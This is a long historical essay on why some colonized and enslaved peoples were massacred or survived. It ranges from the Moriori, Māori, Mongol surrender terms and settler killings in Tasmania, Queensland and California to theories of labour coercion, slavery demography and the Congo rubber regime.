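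Guerrilla tactics and racial difference have nearly the same odds ratio, but guerrilla tactics add far fewer percentage points to the risk. This is probably because MacDonald measured their effect in a kind of colonial war where the risk was already high and had little room to rise. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that we can't tell from his data which of the four conditions matters most. The result for race is the least secure. It wasn't statistically significant in one of his five main models, and it depended on whether he controlled for settlers and war aims. Only about one case in nine involved no racial difference, so he had few wars for comparison.

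Two wars in India show that the way a people fought could matter more than how dangerous they were. In the 1840s the Sikhs, who had a large modern army, fought the British East India Company in set-piece battles. British officers praised their courage and exchanged prisoners with them, and the Company did not systematically burn their villages. In 1855 the Santal people of Bengal, a far less dangerous enemy, fought the Company as guerrillas for six months. The Company destroyed their villages, and the governor general wrote that they had "ceased to deserve mercy".

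The effect of race is easiest to see in southern Africa. Britain held Boer civilians in concentration camps, where thousands died of disease and malnutrition, but officials tried to improve the camps after critics at home protested. When Zulu people rebelled in 1906, colonial forces drove starving women and children back into the bush, and in two of the main "battles" they killed every African male they met. MacDonald concludes that the British felt some need to limit the violence when their enemy was white.

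Settlers had their own reasons to attack civilians. They could take land and cattle, and many wanted to force the colonized population back into submission. After an uprising in Algeria in 1945, settler vigilantes executed more than a quarter of the adult men in the town of Guelma.

MacDonald also argues that colonial governments often killed because they governed weakly. A few officials might be responsible for a huge population and have little control beyond the coast or the capital. When people rebelled, these officials relied on settler militias or local allies, and needed them too much to discipline them. During a war in West Africa in 1900, Britain was much stronger than the Asante, but its officials there had few reliable troops. They recruited fighters from the Asante's traditional enemies and stood by while these fighters murdered, raped and enslaved Asante women and children. Hazlett's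 finding that weaker states were more likely to commit genocide is consistent with MacDonald's argument.

Where the colonial power had its own administrators and police, it could restrain its forces better. MacDonald's examples come from British India and include the 1921 revolt by the Moplahs, a Muslim community in the south. The government there forbade its troops to persecute the local people. This was restraint only by the standards of colonial war, since government forces killed more than 2,000 rebels and more than 60 prisoners suffocated in a closed railway wagon.

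All of MacDonald's cases are wars, so they exclude peoples who submitted without a fight and those whom settlers killed a few at a time. His data can show which ways of resisting were most dangerous, but not whether it would have been safer not to resist.

### The Moriori

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, did not resist. They were Polynesians, like the Māori, and had lived there for several centuries. According to their traditions, a leader called Nunuku had forbidden killing. Two men with a quarrel could fight with sticks, but had to stop as soon as one bled. In 1791, the crew of a visiting British ship shot a Moriori man in a scuffle. The Moriori reportedly decided that they were partly to blame and should greet future visitors peacefully.

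In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived from New Zealand on a European ship. The two tribes had lost their earlier homes during years of war between Māori tribes armed with muskets. They brought guns, clubs and axes. Many were ill after the voyage, and the Moriori looked after them. The newcomers then began to walk across the islands, claiming the land as they went.

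About 1,700 Moriori lived on the islands, and they held a council to decide what to do. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, since the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers. The elders answered that Nunuku's law was a moral duty they couldn't set aside, even when they were in danger. The council chose to keep the peace and share the islands.

The Māori attacked anyway. They killed about 300 people, enslaved the rest, and forbade the Moriori to marry one another. Disease killed many of the survivors and, by Moriori accounts, others died of despair. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left. One of the attackers later told a New Zealand court that they had taken the land and caught the people according to custom. In 1870 the court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to the conquerors.

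The Moriori had done nothing to provoke the attack, so this is strong evidence that harmlessness isn't enough to protect a people whose land someone else wants. It's weaker evidence that fighting would have saved them. They had numbers on their side, but the newcomers had muskets and long experience of war. Many Māori tribes that fought without muskets in those years also suffered massacre or enslavement. The Moriori had no allies either, and they could not easily leave. (People often describe them as extinct, but they have many living descendants, who signed a settlement with the New Zealand government in 2020.)

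### The Māori and the Treaty of Waitangi

Less than five years after the attack on the Moriori, the British government asked the Māori of New Zealand for their consent to British rule. There were then perhaps 80,000 Māori in the country and only about 2,000 Europeans. Many Māori owned muskets and knew how to use them. William Hobson, the naval officer Britain had sent to acquire the country, had almost no troops. On 6 February 1840 he and about 40 chiefs signed a treaty at Waitangi, and more than 500 chiefs had signed it by the end of the year.

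The Māori ability to fight was only part of the reason for the treaty. Missionaries and some officials in London wanted to protect the Māori, and the government worried about French ambitions and about a private company that was already sending settlers. Some chiefs also wanted British help controlling unruly Europeans. But Britain had founded its colonies in Australia without any such treaty, among peoples who lived in smaller groups and had no guns. Doing the same in New Zealand would have been very expensive.

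In the English text, the chiefs gave up their sovereignty, but in the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they gave the British a right of government and kept full chieftainship over their lands, villages and treasures. In both versions, the British promised that Māori could keep their land for as long as they wished.

The British respected the Treaty of Waitangi more when they were weak. A northern chief, Hōne Heke, went to war against them in 1845, and British troops suffered heavy losses when they tried to storm a Māori fort at Ōhaeawai. The governor, George Grey, eventually made peace, pardoned the rebels and confiscated none of their land. By about 1860, immigration had made Europeans the majority. In 1863 Grey, governor again, invaded the Waikato region, and the British side grew to more than 10,000 troops. The government then confiscated more than a million hectares across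 several regions, including land owned by people who had never rebelled. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed the treaty as "a simple nullity".

Māori lost much of their remaining land through sales and through a court that made communal land easier to buy. Their population had fallen to about 42,000 by 1896, largely because of disease. They nevertheless survived as a people, with their own seats in parliament from 1867. The treaty became useful again in 1975, when New Zealand set up a tribunal to investigate breaches of it. Since the 1990s the government has apologized to many tribes, paid compensation and returned some land. The compensation covers only a small part of what they lost.

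### Mongol terms of surrender

In the thirteenth century, Mongol commanders often demanded that a city submit before they attacked it. If the city gave in, paid tribute and supplied men for the Mongol army, its people could expect to live, but if it resisted, they could expect a massacre. Athens had likewise massacred people on the Greek island of Melos after they resisted in 416 BC.

This policy saved the Mongols many sieges, but it worked only if they spared people who submitted, because people who expect to be massacred either way have little reason to surrender. The Uighurs of Central Asia submitted in 1209, before the Mongols had attacked them, and their ruler kept his throne.

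The promise was less reliable during the invasion of Central Asia and Iran in 1219–21. Samarkand surrendered after a few days. The Mongols let most of the townspeople live but killed much of the garrison, including soldiers who had surrendered. They also demanded a large ransom and took away thousands of craftsmen and conscripts. Merv surrendered after Genghis Khan's son Tolui offered assurances of safety, but his army then killed nearly everyone except some craftsmen and children. Herat also surrendered to Tolui, who killed the garrison but spared most of the population. When the city rebelled soon afterwards, the Mongols returned and destroyed it.

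It's hard to know how often the Mongols kept their word. Much of the evidence comes from Persian chroniclers such as Juvaini, who worked for the Mongols and reported a count of more than 1.3 million dead at Merv. Modern historians regard such figures as far too high, and exaggerated stories would have helped the Mongols frighten other cities. Still, the cases suggest that surrendering early was safer than surrendering late. The caliph of Baghdad refused to submit in 1258 and surrendered only when the city could no longer hold out. The Mongols killed him and sacked Baghdad. Their commander, Hülegü, later wrote to the king of France that more than 200,000 people had died.

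Tolui's conduct at Merv also shows a weakness in any bargain that disarms one side. Before the gates opened, the city's defenders could still delay his army and kill his soldiers. Afterward, he risked losing only other cities' trust in his promises, and he seems to have decided that he could accept that loss.

### Threat and bargaining power

Being dangerous could therefore help a people or get it killed, depending on whether the dominant group could gain safety by making a deal. Māori chiefs could make war expensive, and they could also agree to peace and persuade many of their followers to keep it. Villagers who fed guerrillas were dangerous enough to attack, but they usually had no such offer to make. Even if they wanted to stop feeding the rebels, the rebels might force them to continue, and the army couldn't tell whom to believe.

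A dominant group has one less reason to kill a harmless people. Being harmless probably saved lives in nonviolent uprisings, where the government mainly worried about losing power. It did little to protect the Moriori, because the newcomers wanted their islands. It also did little to protect the peoples of Tasmania and California, even though they were never strong enough to drive the colonists out.

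Bargaining power gave better protection but could be lost. The treaty's promise about land did not change between 1840 and 1863, but by 1863 more settlers wanted the land and the government had enough soldiers to take it.

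## What happened where conquerors wanted only the land?

For a time, the British had reasons to deal with Māori because Māori could fight, trade and sign treaties. In other colonies, settlers wanted the land and almost nothing from the people living on it. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued that such settlers have a lasting reason to get rid of the inhabitants, whether or not they intend to kill them.

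### Wolfe's argument

Wolfe starts from what colonists want. In British India and much of tropical Africa, a small number of Europeans ruled a large population and lived off its work. These rulers could be brutal, but they lost money if their subjects died or left. Settlers instead do the work themselves or import others to do it. In *The Settler Complex* (2013), Wolfe calls land the irreducible element of settler colonialism.

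People whose labour a colony needs can slow down, strike or run away, so their masters have to take some notice. Native people whom the settlers don't employ lack this leverage. They also live on the land the settlers want and have an older claim to it. Wolfe described invasion as "a structure not an event" because this claim doesn't lapse when the fighting stops. A people that survives on a reserve can still ask for its land back.

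Settlers can also remove a people without killing them. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* calls settler colonialism "inherently eliminatory but not invariably genocidal". In an interview for The Pinky Show's *What is Settler Colonialism?*, Wolfe called assimilation a way of getting rid of Native people "by converting them into settlers". He saw the same logic in American racial rules. Native Americans could stop counting as Indian after a few generations of marriage with outsiders, which left fewer people with a claim to land. By contrast, a person with any known African ancestry counted as Black, and under slavery an enslaved woman's children added to her owner's wealth.

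The argument explains why settlers want the inhabitants gone, but not when settlers will kill them. In Tasmania, Queensland and California, settlers killed a great many of the inhabitants.

| | Tasmania | Queensland | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period of killing | 1824–1831 | 1840s–1890s | 1846–1873 |
| Native population before | Usually put at 3,000 to 7,000 in 1803, though one estimate is 15,000 | More than 250,000, on a high estimate | Perhaps 150,000 in 1846 |
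| Native population after | A few hundred by 1835 | Less than a tenth of the earlier figure | About 30,000 in 1873 |
| Native people killed | Probably about 600 in the east | Estimates run from 30,000 to 65,000 | At least 9,492 to 16,094 |
| Newcomers killed | More than 200 | About 1,500 | Fewer than 1,500 |
| Who killed native people | Settlers, soldiers and police | Native Police and settlers | Vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers |
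| What the government did | Declared martial law, then moved the survivors to an island | Ran the Native Police | Paid for militia campaigns and sent the army |

### Tasmania

Britain began to colonize Tasmania in 1803, but fighting was limited until about 1817, when the colonists turned to large-scale sheep farming and took over the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. George Arthur became lieutenant governor in 1824. According to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*, he at first prosecuted captured Aboriginal fighters as criminals. In 1826 he declared them insurgents, which allowed soldiers and police to raid Aboriginal camps without provocation. In 1828 he put the settled districts under martial law. In 1830 he sent more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the country in a line to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people, but they captured only two.

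Most of the killing happened in small attacks that left few records. *December Fourteen*, from So That We Remember, gives the reported deaths in eastern Tasmania between 1824 and 1831 as 219 colonists and 260 Aboriginal people, but the historian Nicholas Clements thinks the true Aboriginal figure was closer to 600. Even on his figure, fewer than three Aboriginal people died for each colonist, compared with an average of perhaps ten across Australia. The Aboriginal Tasmanians were unusually effective fighters, but colonists still probably killed more than half of those in the war zone, where only about 1,000 lived, according to the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014).

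In 2002 Keith Windschuttle disputed this history, claiming that massacres were rare and that more settlers than Aboriginal people died. He reached his totals by rejecting many reports that other historians accept. Ryan (2009) answered that Windschuttle was the latest in a long line of writers to play down the massacres. Historians also disagree about how many Tasmanians had died of disease before the war began, partly because nobody knows how large the Tasmanian population was in 1803.

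The war ended with an expulsion. Arthur made a verbal agreement with a leading chief, Mannalargenna, that the chief's people would leave for a sanctuary on an island in Bass Strait. The government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where disease killed many of them, and by 1847 only 47 were left. (Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, and many of its members descend from Aboriginal women and the seal hunters who lived on nearby islands.) Neither Arthur nor his superiors in London wanted this result. The minister responsible for the colonies had warned that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave an "indelible stain" on Britain's record. But for most of the war the government kept giving settlers the land that the two sides were fighting over.

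### Queensland

Sheep and cattle farmers began entering what is now Queensland in about 1840. In the early 1860s, at the height of the land rush, their frontier advanced by up to 300 kilometres a year. Queensland became a separate colony with its own parliament in 1859, so the colonists who wanted the land also ran the government.

That government relied mainly on the Native Police, in which white officers commanded Aboriginal troopers, usually from distant districts. The Queensland State Archives' *Queensland Frontier Wars* describes the force's sole purpose as the violent elimination of Indigenous resistance, which officials called "dispersal". Many colonists themselves linked Aboriginal people's survival to their labour. Carl Lumholtz, a Norwegian ethnographer who travelled through Queensland in the early 1880s, heard them remark that Aboriginal people were unwilling to work and "hence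 they are not fit to live".

Few records give the number of dead, so historians have tried to calculate it. In *'I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed'*, Evans and Ørsted-Jensen (2014) collected evidence on the number of Native Police camps, how long each operated and how often patrols went out. They used surviving reports to estimate how many patrols attacked people and how many people each attack killed, then multiplied these figures. Adding an estimate for killings by settlers brought the total to at least 65,180 Aboriginal deaths, according to a press article archived by News Sniffer. Monash Lens' *The 'frontier wars'* gives 66,680 Indigenous deaths. The difference of 1,500 roughly equals the number of deaths on the settlers' side, so the larger figure probably includes both.

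Mark Finnane and Jonathan Richards think the method is unreliable. According to the Harry Gentle Resource Centre's *Speculating about genocide*, they found errors in the counting and calculation, and they argue that the surviving records are a biased sample. If officials or newspapers were more likely to record patrols that killed people, applying the recorded death tolls to every patrol would make the total far too high. Finnane and Richards accept that colonists killed large numbers of Aboriginal people. Ørsted-Jensen's earlier estimate, which Honest History reports, was well over 30,000 Aboriginal deaths against 1,490 on the settlers' side, which is still about 20 to one.

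Researchers at the University of Newcastle have instead mapped individual massacres. The university's *New evidence reveals Aboriginal massacres committed on extensive scale* (2022) reports that Australia had more massacres between 1860 and 1930 than between 1788 and 1860, and that the later ones were better organized. This result covers the whole country and gives no total for Queensland, but it doesn't depend on multiplying patrols by an average death toll.

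### California

The United States took California from Mexico in 1846, and the discovery of gold in 1848 brought in hundreds of thousands of people within a few years. The historian Benjamin Madley examined the evidence for every killing of California Indians he could find from 1846 to 1873, when the army defeated the last organized resistance in the state. USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* reports that he counted 370 massacres and between 9,492 and 16,094 deaths, though the count probably misses many killings.

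Private groups committed much of the violence. Around 1860, H. L. Hall, who managed livestock for one of northern California's largest landowners, provoked a conflict with the Yuki people and recruited men willing to kill every Yuki they met. The Yuki numbered perhaps 12,000 when settlers entered their valleys in the mid-1850s and no more than 300 ten years later.

According to Truthout's *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, two governors threatened to annihilate California's native peoples, and legislators funded militia campaigns against them. Congress repaid much of the money. During the Civil War, the federal army increased its own campaigns in California.

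Even so, the killings Madley documented account for only a small part of the collapse. UCLA's *An American Genocide* puts the fall in population at about 120,000, and these killings make up between 8 and 13 per cent of that. Hunger, exposure and disease killed many of the others, and fewer children were born. Government policy contributed to these deaths. At the Round Valley Reservation, officials cut native workers' rations to between 160 and 390 calories a day, although the reservations owned hundreds of cattle.

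### Why stock farmers were so destructive

All three cases involved livestock. Adhikari (2014), in *'We are Determined to Exterminate Them'*, compared colonies in southern Africa, Australia and North America and concluded that settlers were most destructive where farmers raising animals for world markets moved onto hunter-gatherers' land. He defines genocide more narrowly than the United Nations does, as the intentional destruction of a whole group, or of so much of it that it can't reproduce itself biologically or culturally.

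Crop farmers usually spread outwards from land they have fenced. Stock farmers can move much faster, since sheep and cattle need wide pastures and can walk to market. The animals trample edible plants and foul the waterholes, and the farmers shoot the game. People who have lost their food then kill sheep or cattle, and the farmers respond by attacking whole camps. A stock farmer lives far from his neighbours, is often in debt and has reason to fear a raid, so he may attack before anyone has threatened him. He also needs few workers.

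Hunter-gatherers were badly placed to resist because a band seldom had more than ten men of fighting age and produced no surplus that could feed an army. Mounted men with guns could surround a sleeping camp and attack at dawn, with women and children in the line of fire. Farmers on three continents defended killing children in nearly the same words. One in Queensland told Lumholtz that the children "would in time become cattle killers", which resembles the argument Ohlendorf later made about Jewish children.

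Adhikari thinks that demand for wool and meat largely determined how quickly livestock farmers destroyed Indigenous societies. Tasmania and Victoria supplied wool to British mills, and in each colony settlers destroyed Aboriginal societies within about 15 years of large-scale sheep farming arriving. In South Africa's Cape Colony, where farmers had a smaller market, the destruction of the San hunter-gatherers continued through the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Racism made killing easier to justify, but Adhikari doesn't think it was the main cause. The Griqua, an African people of mainly Khoikhoi descent, took up commercial herding in the 1810s and 1820s and then killed San as readily as white farmers did.

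Adhikari's best counterexample comes from Ghanzi, in what is now Botswana. White farmers settled among San there in the late nineteenth century, and the two groups lived together fairly peacefully. The farmers were isolated, the land was dry and the market was small, so they hunted and gathered food themselves and left much of the land unfenced. They also needed San workers. Adhikari argues that this case supports his theory, because the Ghanzi farmers had too little chance of profit to count as truly commercial. He may be right, but Ghanzi differed from the other cases in several ways, and missionaries and outside oversight may also have restrained the farmers.

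He and his colleagues chose their cases to examine a pattern he had already noticed, and they studied none from Latin America or Asia. So they can show how stock farming led to mass killing in a series of places, but not how often it did so.

### Disease, lost food and hunger

Settlers could destroy a people without shooting many of them. On the Canadian prairies, direct killing was limited, but the Indigenous population fell by half between 1870 and 1900. The government moved Indigenous peoples to reserves under treaties, and hunters had wiped out the great buffalo herds by the late 1880s. People starved on the reserves, and the government at first failed to help and later refused to.

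Hunter-gatherers were slow to recover from such losses. Women rarely had more than four children, born several years apart, and venereal diseases that settlers brought made many women infertile. Some groups survived for years on poor land until a drought left them without food or water.

The largest collapse was in the Americas as a whole. Estimates of the population in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In 2019 Alexander Koch and his colleagues at University College London combined published regional estimates and arrived at about 60 million, with the middle half of their results between 45 and 78 million. They calculated that it had fallen by about 90 per cent by 1600.

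Most historians agree that epidemics killed more people than violence did, but they disagree about how much deadlier conquest made the epidemics. One explanation for the deaths is that smallpox, measles and other diseases were new to the Americas, so whole communities fell ill together and no one was well enough to fetch food and water. Some epidemics spread ahead of the Europeans. Smallpox killed a large share of the peoples of the northern Plains in 1781–82, when the only outsiders there were a few traders.

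Critics of this explanation argue that a population can usually recover from an epidemic if left alone. They also point to places where the collapse came before the worst diseases. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, a Spanish census in 1514 found only about 26,000 native people, where there had probably been hundreds of thousands. Smallpox did not arrive until 1518. Earlier infections may have gone unrecorded, but violence, hunger and forced labour must explain a good part of the loss.

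*Settler Colonialism and Beyond* (Greer, 2019) describes how war and epidemics spread together from the colonies of New Mexico and South Carolina in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. In the St Lawrence Valley, however, the Indigenous population grew alongside the French one. Migration may explain some of that growth, since the French encouraged Indigenous people to settle near them, but the case still shows that European contact did not always lead to a local collapse. New diseases probably explain the first wave of deaths in many places, but conquest better explains why so many peoples went on shrinking for a century or more, as displacement and hunger kept them from recovering.

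### Objections to Wolfe

Greer disagrees with Wolfe's followers mainly about labour. For two centuries, Europeans in what is now Canada mostly wanted furs and depended on Native hunters to supply them. Around 1680, the Hudson's Bay Company told one of its governors not to occupy land without buying it from the people who lived there. Greer regards this as a different kind of colonialism. It could still do great harm through war and disease, but most of that harm did not come from attempts to empty the land.

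This objection limits where the theory applies, but it also supports Wolfe's reasoning, because Europeans who needed Native people had less reason to remove them. Western Australia is harder for him to explain. Cattle farmers there wanted Aboriginal land, but they also relied on Aboriginal labour because they could find few other workers. They dispossessed these workers and treated them harshly, yet Aboriginal communities had a better chance of surviving there than in Queensland. Wolfe's contrast between wanting land and wanting labour therefore works better as a scale than as two separate kinds of colony.

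Peoples under the same rulers could also meet different fates. When German settlers moved into San country in Namibia after 1908, the colonial government adopted a policy of exterminating the San, whom it considered worthless as workers. It spared the Damara, another hunter-gatherer people, whom it considered useful. But the colony was short of workers, and settlers who called the San worthless captured them to work on farms and in copper mines. Settlers' beliefs about a people's usefulness could matter more than their actual need for its labour.

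Davies (2023), in *The World Turned Outside In*, has a more basic objection to Wolfe's theory, which counts everything from massacre to official recognition of Indigenous peoples as a form of elimination. Davies thinks this leaves Wolfe's followers with little more than a permanent settler will to eliminate. If a massacre and a land settlement both confirm the theory, it's hard to imagine what would count against it. Davies also argues that scholars applied a model based on Australia to the rest of the world, though it did not fully fit even Australian history.

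Cameron (2025), in *Where is Settler Colonialism?*, notes that about 85 per cent of the people in Nunavut, a territory in Canada's far north, are Inuit and that few outsiders stay permanently. In the 1950s the Canadian government moved Inuit families more than 2,000 kilometres north, partly because it wanted Inuit living there to strengthen its claim to the Arctic.

Sai Englert, who defends the theory, replies that settlers don't have to be numerous or permanent, since people who come north for a few years of high wages still share in what the state has taken. Cameron doesn't reject the theory. The Canadian state was trying to secure territory and assimilate the Inuit, which is close to what Wolfe described, but she thinks his theory can't explain everything that happened there. Greer also values Wolfe's insistence that dispossession continues after the frontier closes.

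These replies are reasonable, but they make the theory less useful for predicting what will happen to a people. Wolfe can explain why a settler state may turn from killing to assimilation without giving up its claim to the land, but he can't tell us in advance whether the members of a particular people will be killed or will live under foreign rule.

### Governments that did not stop the settlers

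In Tasmania, Queensland and California, the newcomers wanted the best land and left most of its inhabitants no way to make a living in the new economy. A government with different interests might still have protected them, but Adhikari finds that colonial governments were usually too weak to control a distant frontier, and that even officials who disliked the violence supported the settlers once the colony's income was at risk. Britain's relatively benevolent policy towards the San after 1798 did not stop settlers from taking San land.

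Distance was less important where the settlers had their own government. Queensland's parliament paid for the Native Police, and California's legislature paid for the militia. The federal government in Washington was also far away, but it had an army in California and used it against the native population. Adhikari concludes that the extent to which a state joined in the killing depended largely on how much control settlers had over it.

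## Did being useful protect the weak?

Stock farmers needed few workers, and Adhikari gives this as one reason they were so ready to kill the people on their land. Wolfe contrasts colonists who want land with colonists who want labour, which suggests that people whose labour is wanted should be safer, since a dead worker earns nothing. But masters have also worked people to death where labour was in great demand. They had more reason to keep a worker alive when he was expensive to replace and when the person directing his work would bear the loss if he died.

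### Why scarce workers lost their freedom

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) explained why rulers might force scarce workers to stay where they are instead of letting employers compete for them with better pay. Suppose that land is plentiful and a family needs only a few tools to start a farm. A man who can grow 100 sacks of grain on his own land won't work for a landowner who pays him less. But he would grow only about 100 sacks for the landowner too, so the landowner would have nothing left after paying him. Landowners can therefore live off their estates without working only if the government stops the peasants from leaving. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two can.

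His main case was Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against its neighbours and needed more soldiers than its taxes could support, so it gave them land as a source of income. But there weren't enough peasants to work the land. Many left for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast, and great landowners lured others away with privileges and protection. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and peasants who had been free before 1550 were serfs a hundred years later. Even in the early nineteenth century, Russian novelists told readers how many male serfs a landowner had but seldom mentioned the size of his estate.

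Domar admitted that plentiful land was not enough to produce serfdom, because landowners also needed a government willing to help them. The American North had plenty of land and became a country of family farms. England was harder for him to explain. The Black Death killed a large part of the population after 1348, which made labour scarce, but serfdom did not return. Domar guessed that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other landowners. According to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, his critics argued instead that the plague left many farms vacant, so peasants who disliked their lord's terms had somewhere else to go.

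### When scarcity helps workers and when it hurts them

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model that can produce either result. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes leaving harder, such as guards, friendly courts or confiscating identity papers. He then offers the worker a contract that pays him if the work succeeds and punishes him if it fails. The worker can refuse and run away, but the guns will hurt him before he escapes. If life elsewhere is worth *u* to him and the harm is *g*, running away is worth *u* − *g*, and the employer doesn't have to offer him anything better than that.

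In this model, employers who want more effort also use more force. Suppose that the threat of violence lets an employer cut the reward for a good harvest by one coin. The threat saves half a coin on average if the worker brings in a good harvest half the time, and 0.9 of a coin if he tries harder and succeeds nine times out of ten. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, who has more to gain from the worker's effort, and this is discouraging for people who hope that being useful will keep them safe.

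A shortage of workers can increase or reduce coercion. When there are fewer workers, less grain reaches the market and its price rises, so each worker's effort is worth more and employers use more force to get it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect. The outside option effect reduces coercion. Towns and free farms also raise their wages when workers are scarce, and a worker who could do well elsewhere is expensive to motivate, so his employer settles for less effort and spends less on coercion.

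Which effect wins depends on the gap between the value of a good harvest and what the worker could earn elsewhere. If a fall in population widens the gap, coercion increases, and if it narrows the gap, coercion decreases. These invented figures show how the same plague could have opposite results:

| | Value of a good harvest | Earnings elsewhere | Gap | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plague | 10 | 4 | 6 | |
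| After it, in a region with few towns | 15 | 6 | 9 | Increases |
| After it, in a region with strong towns | 12 | 9 | 3 | Decreases |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death, landowners had more to gain from coercing workers in eastern Europe than in western Europe, where towns were strong. Eastern towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted the region's grain. They offer this as a plausible reading of the history and did not test it. The historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie later applied the same framework to data on more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757, and found that coercion was greater where labour was scarcer.

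Nobody dies in this model, though, so it can explain how hard an employer will press a worker but not whether the employer will keep the worker alive.

### The price of a replacement

Sugar planters in Jamaica could buy new workers from slave ships. *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* (Sheridan, 1983) calculates that the colony needed about 575,000 new workers during the eighteenth century to increase its enslaved population by about 250,000. More than half of the new arrivals only made up for deaths. Without imports, the enslaved population would have shrunk by 3.6 per cent a year in the first quarter of the century, fast enough to halve it in 19 years.

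Planters generally paid more to raise a child to working age than to buy an adult from Africa. They also preferred young men, whose field work would not be interrupted by pregnancy and child care. Records of 121 cargoes show that about nine males arrived for every five females. Planters therefore had little financial reason to help enslaved women have children or to keep those children alive. The yearly rate of decline still fell to 2 per cent by the last quarter of the century. Sheridan attributes this partly to better food, housing and medical care, and partly to growing numbers of women and of people born on the island. Newly arrived Africans had also become more expensive.

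In what became the United States, the enslaved population grew instead. Slave ships brought roughly 400,000 Africans there, many fewer than to Jamaica, but by 1860 the country had nearly four million enslaved people. In the decades before the Civil War, births exceeded deaths by enough to increase their number by about 25 per cent a decade. Enslaved populations in the Caribbean and Brazil commonly shrank by about 20 per cent a decade.

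The cost of replacements can't explain all of this difference. Planters in Maryland and Virginia could still buy Africans in 1710, when births there were already overtaking deaths, and Congress did not ban the trade until 1808. The historian Philip Curtin emphasized disease. Exposed to unfamiliar diseases, perhaps a third of new arrivals died in about their first year, so a colony that kept importing people kept its death rate high. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman blamed low fertility in the Caribbean, which they attributed to African mothers breastfeeding for two years or more. Others have pointed to the tropical climate, the shortage of women, or sugar, the most punishing of the main plantation crops. Cane spoils once cut, so during the harvest the mills ran day and night and people worked shifts of up to 18 hours.

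Southern Louisiana, the one part of the United States where sugar dominated, helps distinguish between these explanations. Planters there bought people from older slave states such as Virginia, so neither the first year on a new continent nor African customs can have made much difference. Malaria was common, but it was equally common in nearby cotton districts, which had no shortage of children. Yet deaths in the sugar districts exceeded births by enough to shrink the enslaved population by about 13 per cent during the 1850s, while the country's enslaved population grew by more than 23 per cent.

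Higher death rates among people over the age of ten account for about 44 per cent of the gap between Louisiana's sugar districts and the rest of the country. Low fertility and the deaths of young children account for another 34 per cent. The remaining 22 per cent comes from a shortage of women, which the sugar planters caused because two thirds of the people they bought were male. Cotton planters bought men and women in about equal numbers. These figures depend on estimates of how many people the sugar planters bought, but the contrast with cotton is too large for small errors to remove.

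The crop mattered a great deal because a planter weighed the price of a new worker against the extra output he could get by overworking the one he had. Enslaved people were expensive in the United States, but sugar was profitable enough for Louisiana planters to pay those prices and keep wearing people out.

After Britain's ban on the slave trade came into force in 1808, sugar planters could no longer buy captives from Africa. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32* (Ward, 2023) reports that many Jamaican slaveholders then favoured better conditions because they wanted the enslaved population to grow. Historians disagree about whether conditions improved, and some argue that workloads became heavier. Jamaica's enslaved population kept shrinking until slavery ended in the 1830s. In Barbados, which also depended on sugar, the enslaved population was growing by about 1817. By then,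 women outnumbered men among the enslaved there, and very few had been born in Africa. The ban gave Jamaican owners a new reason to keep people alive, but they still grew sugar, and their earlier purchases had left the workforce short of young women.

The growth of the enslaved population in the United States does not show that owners treated people well either. Forty-six per cent of enslaved children died before they were 15, compared with 28 per cent of white children in the South. The population grew because women had many babies. Every child who survived was an asset the owner could sell. In the decades before the Civil War, owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people from the older states to the cotton and sugar lands further south, breaking up many families.

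### Hispaniola and the Congo

A planter who overworked people he had bought at least lost what he had paid for them, but the Spaniards who mined gold on Hispaniola had paid nothing for their workers. Under an arrangement called the encomienda, the governor assigned groups of the island's Taíno people to individual colonists, who could demand their labour and were supposed to protect them and teach them Christianity in return. A colonist could not normally sell the people assigned to him, and a new governor might give them to somebody else. Many colonists also hoped to make a fortune quickly and go home. They had a strong incentive to get as much gold as they could while they still controlled the workers, and almost no incentive to consider how many Taíno would be alive in ten years.

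Men spent months at a time in the mines, away from their wives and fields, so villages grew less food and women had fewer children. Nobody knows how many Taíno there were at first. *The Decline of the Tainos, 1492-1542* (2021) gives early estimates of 100,000 to a million for the island. It also quotes Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who became a friar and defended the Taíno, as writing that 60,000 people were left in 1508 and more than three million had died since 1494. Most historians think three million is far too high, but the population collapsed before smallpox reached the island.

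The demographer Massimo Livi Bacci uses this timing to argue against blaming disease alone. In *Las múltiples causas de la catástrofe* (Livi Bacci, 2003), he warns that historians who concentrate on epidemics may seriously distort what happened to the peoples of the Americas. He notes in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* (Livi-Bacci, 2006) that Spaniards who saw the collapse also blamed overwork, the seizure of labour and the disruption of village life. He attributes the destruction of the Taíno mainly to the hunt for gold and to forced work, according to a review of one of his books, *Recensione a Il dittico americano di Massimo Livi Bacci* (Domenici, 2008).

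The Taíno were extremely useful to the colonists, but there were always other people to seize to replace them. As the colonists ran out of workers, they raided the Bahamas and took away nearly all the inhabitants within a few years. They also bought enslaved Africans.

In the Congo almost four centuries later, Europeans wanted rubber. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. *Blood Rubber* (Lowes and Montero, 2016) describes how he gave private companies the right to extract rubber from large areas of forest, and how the companies used violence to make villagers collect it. Villagers owed the rubber as a tax. If they missed their quota, company guards or the colonial army might flog them, take their wives hostage or kill them. Soldiers sometimes cut off hands to prove to their officers that they hadn't wasted bullets.

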